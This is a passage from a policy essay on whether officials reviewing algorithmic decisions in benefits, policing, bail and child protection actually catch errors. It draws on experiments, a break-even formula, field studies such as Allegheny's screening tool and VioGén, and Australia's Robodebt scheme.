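Agencies can also redesign the reviewer's job. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators shut off pumps that they should have left running. The presidential commission on the accident recommended closer attention to how people and machines interact. Better information should also help officials who miss errors because they lack a fact, but it will help less if they have only five minutes per file. Google abandoned self-driving car designs that hand control to a person in an emergency, because it didn't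 think it could make the handover work. An agency that doesn't think it can make human review work could stop asking caseworkers to catch errors and instead hold a senior manager accountable for the system.

### Who may say no

Someone has to hold a veto, and affected people don't all want the same thing. If a pensioners' association rejected the Canadian benefit finder over privacy concerns, seniors who belonged to no association might lose money they were owed. People ranked by a fraud score have good reason to oppose it, but taxpayers also have an interest in the result.

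A federal staff study of Model Cities found that most cities weren't working with groups that truly represented the neighbourhoods. The residents who took part were more often upwardly mobile workers than unemployed, young or very poor people. Some attended three to five meetings a week, which few people could manage. Arnstein listed further objections to community control, including higher costs, fragmented services and the risk that local opportunists would treat the poor as badly as their predecessors had.

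One answer is to leave the decision to elected bodies, as the politician Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued at the time. Arnstein countered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, which had 450,000 residents and one high school, and received no money from the urban renewal programme in its first 15 years. The democratic approval that Green proposes has the same weakness, because a majority could approve a system whose mistakes mainly harm a minority.

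Under a compromise in Philadelphia, residents held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and received more than $20,000 a month, partly to hire their own planners. No plan could go to the city council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences, but the council had the final say. For a benefits system, this arrangement seems easier to defend than an absolute veto, since it forces the agency to bargain without letting one group decide for everybody. But officials rarely offer such an arrangement. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of these, they did so only after angry demands from residents.

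### What the OECD and the UN bodies concede

The OECD already accepts much of the critics' reasoning as it applies to other safeguards. Its warning about weak audits, or "audit washing", is essentially Green's complaint about the official who approves each file. It also acknowledges criticism that impact assessments often leave out some of the people affected and can obscure emotional or psychological harm, so it wants agencies to reassess systems after launch.

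The OECD thinks the public "should have a say" in how governments use AI, which is much weaker than a power to refuse. Its advice to ask whether AI is the right tool leaves that judgement to the agency.

Among the UN texts, the U4SSC toolbox for cities comes closest to the critics' position because it treats deciding against AI as a responsible choice, though it too leaves that choice to the city. The toolbox's conditions for meaningful control (understanding, time and authority) address several of the reasons why reviewers fail. But an official could have all three and still miss most errors, which is why Green asks for test results.

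The UN Committee of Experts calls for every AI initiative to have a clear owner, which partly answers Elish's objection if that owner is a senior manager and not the caseworker who handled the file. UNDP is more open to the charge of humanwashing because it does not define "human-led", so a ministry could adopt the term without changing how it decides claims.

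## Experiments on officials who review AI advice

Green wants agencies to test human review before they rely on it. A simple formula shows what reviewers would have to achieve to pass.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose that software answers yes or no in each case and gets a share *e* of cases wrong. Reviewers reverse a share *d* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct answers. With only two possible answers, reversing an error always corrects it, and reversing a correct answer always creates an error. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only when

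*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

For example, if *e* = 4%, *d* = 30% and *f* = 2%, the software makes 400 errors in 10,000 benefit claims. Reviewers correct 120 of them, which leaves 280, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions, which adds 192 errors and brings the total to 472.

These reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, even though they leave 98% of the correct decisions alone. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 24 to 1, so reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if they are more than 24 times as likely to reverse an error as to reverse a correct decision. Here they are only 15 times as likely. If they still caught 30% of the errors, they would have to overturn fewer than 1.25% of the correct decisions to reduce the total.

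The same reviewers can be useful or harmful depending on the software they check:

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |
| 4% | 400 | 120 | 192 | 472 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

An agency that improves its software but keeps its old review process could therefore end up with more errors than it would have without review. In practice, reviewers' behaviour would probably change too. If they rarely see errors, they may stop looking for them, which would lower *d*, but they may also change fewer correct decisions.

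The formula counts all errors equally, but an agency may consider some worse than others. If all 120 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of a benefit to families, and all 192 new ones were small overpayments, the agency might reasonably think the review worthwhile.

### Lay reviewers and a bail score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use a risk score when they have the final say. They recruited 554 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested. Of the participants, 304, chosen at random, also saw a computer's estimate. Participants earned more for accurate predictions.

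In this experiment, people who saw the score did better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. With a 50% cut-off for high risk, people without the score wrongly gave that rating to 17.7% of the defendants who later stayed out of trouble. The rate was 14.8% for people with the score and 10.1% for the score alone. The score alone was also more accurate overall than the people who saw it.

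Participants also had little idea when to disagree with the score. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. The few participants who said they had simply copied the score did best.

Participants also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than unaided people's estimates, its upward influence on participants' predictions was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen traced this second gap to facts such as previous arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants in the data. The score had already taken these facts into account, so participants were counting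 them twice.

The participants were lay people working for a few dollars, not judges. A more important limit is that the profiles contained the five facts behind the score, plus the defendant's race and gender, so participants had almost no useful information that the software lacked. A caseworker who has visited a family may have much more. The experiment therefore shows how badly people second-guess a statistical score from the same data, but it provides little evidence about the local knowledge that UNDP and the OECD hope frontline staff will contribute.

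*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial at real bail hearings, comparing those with and without the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the tool alone generally did worse than the judge. That last comparison is a statistical estimate, because the tool did not decide any hearings by itself. Still, it reverses the order that Green and Chen found, which is a good reason not to assume that software always beats the official who reviews it.

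### Officials who follow the advice they agree with

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found a weakness among Dutch police officers other than automation bias, the usual worry about reviewers. In an online test, 124 street-level officers considered a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to send the officer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation fitted officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation.

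Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched what they already thought. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Selten and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because officers who don't trust AI blindly can correct its mistakes. But they conclude that fair software can't be expected to correct officers' own biases.

In the extreme case, an officer accepts advice only when it matches the choice they would have made anyway, so their decisions and error rate are the same as they would be without the software. If the officer gets 10% of cases wrong and the software 4%, review raises the error rate from 4% to 10%. If the officer gets only 2% wrong, review halves the software's error rate, but the agency could have had the same result without buying the software. The Dutch officers were not this extreme, and the experiment measured whether they followed the advice, not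 whether they picked the better place.

Selten and colleagues followed up on experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. In a second study, they varied the teacher's ethnic background and found that people follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

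The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. They ran that study soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which they suggest had made officials more alert to bias. If so, other officials might be less careful, and these officials might become less careful as the scandal fades.

Because of selective adherence, an agency that tests its reviewers could miss a serious problem if it calculated only one average for *d* and one for *f*. Reviewers might correct most of the software's false fraud flags against native-born claimants but few of those against immigrants. Total errors would then fall while the gap between the two groups grew. The agency would need to calculate both rates separately for each group, which means planting enough known errors in each group's cases.

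### A better prediction and a different decision

Many official decisions have no answer that an agency could mark as right or wrong. A judge who sets bail must weigh the risk of releasing someone against that person's liberty, and two judges who agree on the risk may reasonably disagree about what to do.

In one experiment, 340 American judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk assessment were more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The assessment may have changed how dangerous the judges thought each defendant was, or it may have made them care more about danger.

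To separate these, Green and Chen (2020) ran an online experiment with 2,140 lay participants, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen compared people who thought a case equally risky and tested whether those who had seen a risk score decided differently from those who had not. If the score only improved people's estimates, both groups should have made the same decisions.

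The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but in the loans task they also made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%.

The bail effect is small, and neither task involved real officials. Green and Chen argue that lay people are a reasonable first test, since judges share many of the same biases and finance professionals show some of them more strongly. But an experienced loan officer has a settled idea of how much risk the scheme should take, and one number on a screen may not change it much.

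If the effect occurs in a real loans office, counting corrected and added errors would not reveal it, because each refusal might look defensible on its own. Managers would see it only if they compared approval rates for applicants of similar risk before and after the agency introduced the score. The legislature that created the scheme would also have reason to object, because a tool that the agency described as support for officials' decisions would have made the loans less generous than the legislature had decided they should be.

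### Explanations, feedback and a first guess

To improve review, agencies often propose explaining the software's output to reviewers, training them or changing what they see on the screen. Green and Chen compared several of these ideas in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). In their experiments, 1,156 lay participants did a bail task and 732 did a task about private loans. Each predicted the outcomes of 40 cases under one of six arrangements.

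On a scale where 0% is the accuracy of unaided people and 100% is the accuracy of the score alone, people who simply saw the score reached 46% in the bail task and 68% in the loans task. People who had to record their own prediction before seeing the score, and could then revise it, reached 60% and 82%, the best result of any arrangement in both tasks.

Part of the improvement seems to come from participants learning from the software with practice, since even the guesses they made before seeing each score were better than those of people who never saw one. Guessing first also made people treat Black and white defendants more similarly. The racial gap in how much the score raised their predictions was about 80% smaller than among people who simply saw the score.

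A benefits agency could copy this fairly easily by hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision. The caseworker then has to spend time working through the whole file, so the software saves much less labour than managers may have expected. Hiding the recommendation could also backfire with officials like the Dutch police officers, who might defend a judgement more stubbornly once they had written it down.

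Telling participants the true outcome after each case made their predictions worse. They reached only 1% in the bail task, which means the score had hardly helped them, and 33% in the loans task. This is probably because an outcome is always yes or no, while a good prediction is usually somewhere in between. A 30% estimate can feel wrong when a defendant fails to appear, even if the risk really was 30%. After their first case, participants made many more predictions of 0% or 100%. Training that shows caseworkers how individual cases turned out could have the same effect, so it would be safer to show them results for large groups of similar cases.

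Explanations listing the facts that had raised or lowered the score did not improve performance either. A more recent experiment on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), gave retired police officers and lay people explanations in text, pictures or a mixture of the two. The mixture increased the officers' trust in the system without improving their decisions. No form of explanation helped people to trust the system to the right degree.

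Along with the null result from the Dutch police, this is fairly consistent evidence against relying on explanations to make review effective, though not all studies agree. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow bad advice. Explanations may also be useful for other reasons, since a claimant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what it was based on.

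Some evidence suggests that working conditions matter too. According to earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a system's recommendations, while having to answer to others for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Lipsky's overloaded welfare officers face both time pressure and complex tasks. Accountability might help them, but if managers hold caseworkers to account only for disagreeing with the software, the safest course is to agree with it.

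In every arrangement Green and Chen tried, participants could not reliably tell how accurate their own guesses or the score had been, and they generally did not rely on the score more when it was right. Guessing first improved their average performance but did not make them good at finding errors.

### Checking a language model's work

The software in most of these experiments was weak by current standards. Green and Chen's bail score used five facts. For a pair of defendants, one who would get into trouble and one who wouldn't, it would rate the first as riskier about two times in three. The Dutch police system was a mock-up. Officials increasingly review text from language models, which are more accurate at many tasks and can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. Greater accuracy makes the break-even point harder to reach, as the earlier table shows. Persuasive text could also make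 errors harder to notice, but the older experiments didn't measure this effect because their participants reviewed numbers and maps.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four co-design workshops in Germany with 12 people who had marked university tests in computer science or psychology. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, had marked 82 answers. The participants had 20 minutes to check its marking, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

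Most of them began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the model's. They couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to concentrate on certain kinds of answer, such as those with full marks or none, unusual answers, and narrow fails. They also wanted to know how confident the model was, so that they could start with the marks it was least confident about.

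The break-even formula supports this. In the example of 10,000 claims and 400 errors, suppose the software could pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contained 200 of the errors. If the same reviewers looked only at these, they would correct 60 errors and add 16, so the total would fall to 356. Reviewing all 10,000 claims raised it to 472 and took ten times the work. But this approach depends on the software correctly identifying doubtful cases, and the EDPS has warned that automated systems are often bad at this. The agency would still need to check a random sample of the other 9,000.

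The participants also sketched the screens they would have liked. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, and two left out the button for accepting each mark, because it tempted them to mark everything again. Leaving out the button would save effort, but the agency could no longer tell whether someone had read and approved an answer or nobody had opened it. Other sketches gave the AI a human name or made it a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a more human-like system could make overseers more biased in its favour.

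One participant disliked taking away marks that the model had wrongly awarded, because the student would have kept them if nobody had looked. Another felt better about the work when looking for students who had failed unfairly. If caseworkers feel the same way, they will correct wrongful refusals more willingly than overpayments.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months to see what happens when oversight becomes part of someone's job, which a 20-minute exercise can't show. The tutors reviewed chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. This is a light load compared with that of a benefits office, but the tutors still called the work boring and tedious, and they mentioned it less and less at their weekly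 meetings.

In the ninth week, the researchers gave tutors new tools to choose which chats to review, save difficult ones, share examples with each other, receive comments on their own reviews and message students directly. Tutors particularly liked choosing chats and sharing them with colleagues. Most also said they felt more competent afterwards.

The tools did not resolve the overseers' main complaint, that they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments only once, to revise the assistant's standing instructions, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't make up for a missing link between what overseers report and what the system does. In a benefits office, managers could provide that link by telling caseworkers which of their overrides had led to a correction in the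 software.

The tutors were not officials, there were only eight of them, and neither study measured whether the new designs helped people catch more errors. But the tutors had never agreed on how the assistant should behave, a problem many agencies are likely to share. One tutor realised they had treated something as a fault in one chat and seen it the opposite way in another. An agency whose caseworkers disagree like this has to settle what counts as a wrong decision before it tests them. Otherwise it can't tell which overrides were corrections and which were new mistakes.

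## What officials did with algorithmic scores in real offices

Unlike participants in online experiments, officials who override a risk score can affect whether someone goes to jail or loses a benefit. They may have to justify the override to a supervisor and may take the blame if it goes wrong. They also often have information about a case that the software lacks. Their override rates range from under 1% in Polish job centres to about a third of the highest-risk reports at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania.

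### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups at almost 350 local job centres. The software used 24 facts about each person, some from registration, such as age and disability, and some from an interview. Clerks asked questions that sounded open-ended but had to pick each answer from a list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. The third group, about 30% of the unemployed, had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

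Clerks could accept or reject the software's choice of group. Early statistics suggest that they rejected just under 1 in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Rejections were rare mainly because clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision.

The job centres did not think the software was nearly always right, though that could explain such a low rate. In a government evaluation, 44% of them called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group.

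Clerks may have influenced the results more than the 1% suggests. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it but had ways to work around it. For example, a clerk choosing among 22 possible answers could affect the result before the software calculated it. This might help the person at the desk, but it leaves no record that would show managers the scoring is wrong.

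Institutional oversight eventually stopped the system. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. Officers answer questions such as whether he used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour, and the software adds up the answers using fixed weights. Women with low scores get an occasional discreet check, while those with high scores may get regular patrols, a place in a shelter or an alarm button.

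Police officers in Spain can raise a VioGén risk score by hand if they see a greater danger. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* gives the same figure and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also puts acceptance at about 95%, although officers are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it.

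The evidence on VioGén's results is more favourable than the evidence on Poland's profiling. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. But the article also describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the score, she went home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

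By November 2024 VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases, and it rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk. To find the few among them in serious danger, officers would need information that the questionnaire misses. The women could provide some of it, but only 35% knew their score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. A woman who doesn't know that the software rated her as low risk can't easily explain to an officer why the rating is wrong.

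### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. To judge that, an agency has to know what happened to the people concerned, but the official's decision often determines whether anyone can know. Researchers call this the selection problem.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants, and judges release 900 of them but jail the other 100. Police later rearrest 90 of the 900, or 10%. The court's records can't show how many of the jailed defendants would also have committed crimes if released. If 50 would have, the judges had noticed a danger that the tool missed, but if only 10 would have, the judges could have done as well by choosing 100 people at random.

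When judges release people whom the tool recommended jailing, the results are visible. Courts and newspapers therefore learn much more about mistaken leniency than about mistaken severity. A judge who worries about blame has a reason to override the tool mainly to jail people it recommended releasing.

A related problem in VioGén is that later events may not show whether an officer was right to raise a woman's risk score. If she gets patrols and nobody attacks her, the officer may have overestimated the danger, or the patrols may have prevented an attack.

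Researchers have partial solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges, whose cases were similar because they were assigned almost at random. Others have randomly chosen which cases officials see a score for, or used outcomes that are recorded whatever the official decides.

Researchers can check whether judges treat similar scores alike without knowing the outcomes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They may have based some of those overrides on real information about danger, but it is hard to see why a county's racial makeup should affect how often judges follow the tool.

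Another study cited there looked at human errors in sentencing recommendations in Maryland. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low. This benefited defendants, but it means that judges were a much better check on errors that were too high than on errors that were too low.

### How the Allegheny tool works

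The Allegheny Family Screening Tool supports staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, call screeners decide whether an investigator should visit the family.

Before August 2016, screeners relied on their own judgement. They could look up a family's dealings with the courts, the jail and other county services, but they had little guidance on how to use these records, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked. Now a screener reviews the allegation and the records, then runs the tool. The tool estimates the risk that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates, and shows the screener the highest score in the household.

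What appears on the screen depends on the score and the children's ages. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe three possibilities, though the county has changed the exact cut-offs over time:

| Report | What the screener sees | Default | To go against the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", without a number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
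| Score below 11 and no child under 12 | "Low Risk Protocol", without a number | Don't investigate | No special approval |
| Any other report | The score, from 1 to 20 | None | Not applicable |

The investigators who visit families don't see the score, so it shouldn't influence what they find.

The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. According to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county later dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. So a screener might have been right to ignore a high score even if the prediction was accurate.

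### Screeners and a faulty score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been distorting some scores, because database queries had returned zeros for families that had a history. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for a mandatory investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this rare opportunity to study how officials treated wrong scores in real cases. It analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and recalculated the scores that the tool should have given.

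Screeners took the tool's scores into account but did not always follow them. After its launch, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose more families with high scores and fewer with low ones. They investigated only 66% of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close the rest. Among cases marked by mistake, they investigated 57%.

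Screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After those investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. The screeners had apparently found families who needed help but whom the tool had scored too low.

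These results are more encouraging than those of most experiments with lay people, but screeners still investigated most of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked as high-risk. The recalculated score is also only what the software would have displayed without the fault, not the truth about a family. Even when a high score is accurate, a screener can have a good reason to close the case, such as a recent visit by an investigator. The 34% override rate therefore can't be used as an error rate in the break-even formula.

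Unlike Green and Chen's participants, the screeners had heard the allegation and could open the original records, which still contained the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so new recruits who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

The screen did not show the facts behind each score. The researchers think that if it had, screeners might have discovered the fault, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records. Officials can be good at correcting individual scores without discovering why so many are wrong.

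### Whether the tool narrowed racial gaps

The early study found no clear change in racial disparities after the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who had more years of data (79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019), found that they narrowed. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving white children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or about 31%. For the highest-scoring reports, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%.

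Most of these high-scoring reports fall under the rule that makes investigation the default. The tool therefore seems to have narrowed the gap largely by limiting screeners' discretion, although they could still override it. Across all scores, the gap grew again in later years, but the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

Worse decisions about everyone could also narrow the gap, so the researchers checked for mistakes. They counted cases in which screeners closed a report but a child involved entered foster care within six months. The rate of these missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The rate of investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

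This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the county could have contributed, though the racial gap did not seem to be shrinking before the launch. The authors also have an interest in the subject, as Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead a research programme on such tools and Vaithianathan's centre developed a similar one for Colorado.

### Trials with and without a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of that Colorado tool. In one of the state's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to choose which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see scores for only some families, chosen at random. Grimon and Mills followed the 4,681 children in the trial through statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not a social worker visited the family.

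As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. But it came with no default, and teams were free to ignore it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The software used family history but not the new allegation, so a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could have a low score even though state law required an investigation.

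Children whose teams could see the score had fewer of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. A combined index of these visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, but chance would produce a difference at least that large slightly more often. Grimon and Mills had chosen the types of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home. The trial is promising but not conclusive evidence that the score protected children.

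Teams investigated about 30% of families with or without the score, and they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families when they could see it. Instead, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores when they had it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% otherwise. The children whom these teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards.

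In their meeting notes, teams with the score wrote slightly more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

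Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the software alone had chosen the 30% of families with the highest scores. Because of the selection problem, they had to make assumptions, and these favored the software. For instance, they assumed that children would have been no worse off if the software had cancelled a visit that staff had made. Even so, teams with the score did about as well as the software alone or better, though the difference was too small to be sure of. The software alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the score. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving staff a score than for the claim that staff with a score do better than full automation.

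Evidence from another Colorado county makes it less clear that such tools influence staff. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, where some teams could see scores. Workers noticed very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they said the tool relied too much on the past or lacked context. They changed a decision because of a high score only twice.

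The workers were right that the tool lacked context, but they could give that explanation whether they or the tool had made the mistake. Their behaviour resembles the selective adherence of the Dutch police officers. The transcripts don't contradict Grimon and Mills, though, because a score can change what a team discusses even if nobody cites it as the reason for a decision.

In Northampton County, supervisors seem to have used a score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors received the score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew. The fall in reports is harder to interpret than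 hospital records would be, because neighbours and teachers have less reason to report concerns about a child who is no longer living at home.

### Language models as assistants

Officials increasingly use language models to prepare their work, but there is much less evidence on when they reject the output. One pilot began in autumn 2025 at four planning authorities in the United Kingdom. Authorities there must publish applications while protecting personal data, so staff spend a lot of time blacking out names and signatures. The system suggests what to black out, fills in details such as a document's title and date, and marks features on drawings. An officer must confirm each suggestion.

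*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) reports that in a controlled test before the pilot, users accepted 92% of the system's suggestions and the median time per document fell from 65 to 35 seconds. Barber works for Arcus Global, whose planning software hosts the system.

The 92% covers only what the system suggested. In the same test, the system found 96% of the personal details in the documents. Requiring an officer to approve every suggestion would not catch the other 4%. The officer could find those only by reading the documents, which would use up much of the time saved.

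For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. They tested whether Llama 3.1, an older language model that can run on an agency's own computers, could follow families' progress through caseworkers' notes. The model could help signal progress towards agreed goals, but it failed on cases that required a social worker's judgement, which is where caseworkers would have wanted help. Because the researchers used past notes, the study doesn't show how caseworkers would treat the model's advice in a live case.

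### When an override is likely to help

None of these studies varied the officials' working conditions to see which mattered. But the offices differ in ways that fit the results, most clearly in how much information officials have that the tool lacks. Screeners in Allegheny and teams in Colorado had the new allegation, while Green and Chen's lay participants had little to add to the score. Extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides, however. Grimon and Mills cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang both as a source of concern about questionable overrides and as evidence that experts can use context to correct a tool's biases.

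Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of the software may even help, because staff then know what they need to add. This is risky if the missing information would make the software much more accurate. Language models can now read written allegations, so officials may soon have no information that the software lacks, unless they learn things in person that nobody has written down.

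Using such information takes time. Three-quarters of the Colorado decisions took less than 15 minutes, but a ten-minute discussion among five people uses 50 minutes of staff time. An agency that gives one clerk a few minutes per case shouldn't expect similar results.

Officials also need to be able to disagree without risking their jobs. The software allowed Polish clerks to reject a profile, but they feared what their supervisors would say. Allegheny's screeners had to ask a supervisor before closing a high-risk case, yet they closed about a third of these cases. Requiring a second opinion evidently doesn't always stop people from overriding a tool, and it may reassure them by sharing the responsibility. In Colorado the whole team had to agree, so no worker had to answer for the decision alone.

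But protection from blame doesn't improve officials' judgement. Allegheny's screeners didn't learn what happened to families, whether or not they had sent an investigator, so they had little chance to find out which of their overrides had been mistakes.

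## What happened when governments automated decisions

Child protection staff in Pennsylvania and Colorado could improve on a risk score because they knew things about families that were missing from the data. But the harm from automation does not depend only on whether officials take part. Among the best-known failures, Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from most cases, but in Michigan many findings of unemployment fraud were wrong even when staff took part, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal officials handled the files. Sweden makes over a hundred million decisions a year without an official, and its national auditors found real benefits in this.

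### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their earnings each fortnight, and the law based their benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The department compared these reports with tax records, which showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If the two differed and the claimant didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as the claimant's real income.

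Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
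| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435 for a woman who owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or short-term work. The Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that ministers and senior officials should have seen this problem. According to the court's summary, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

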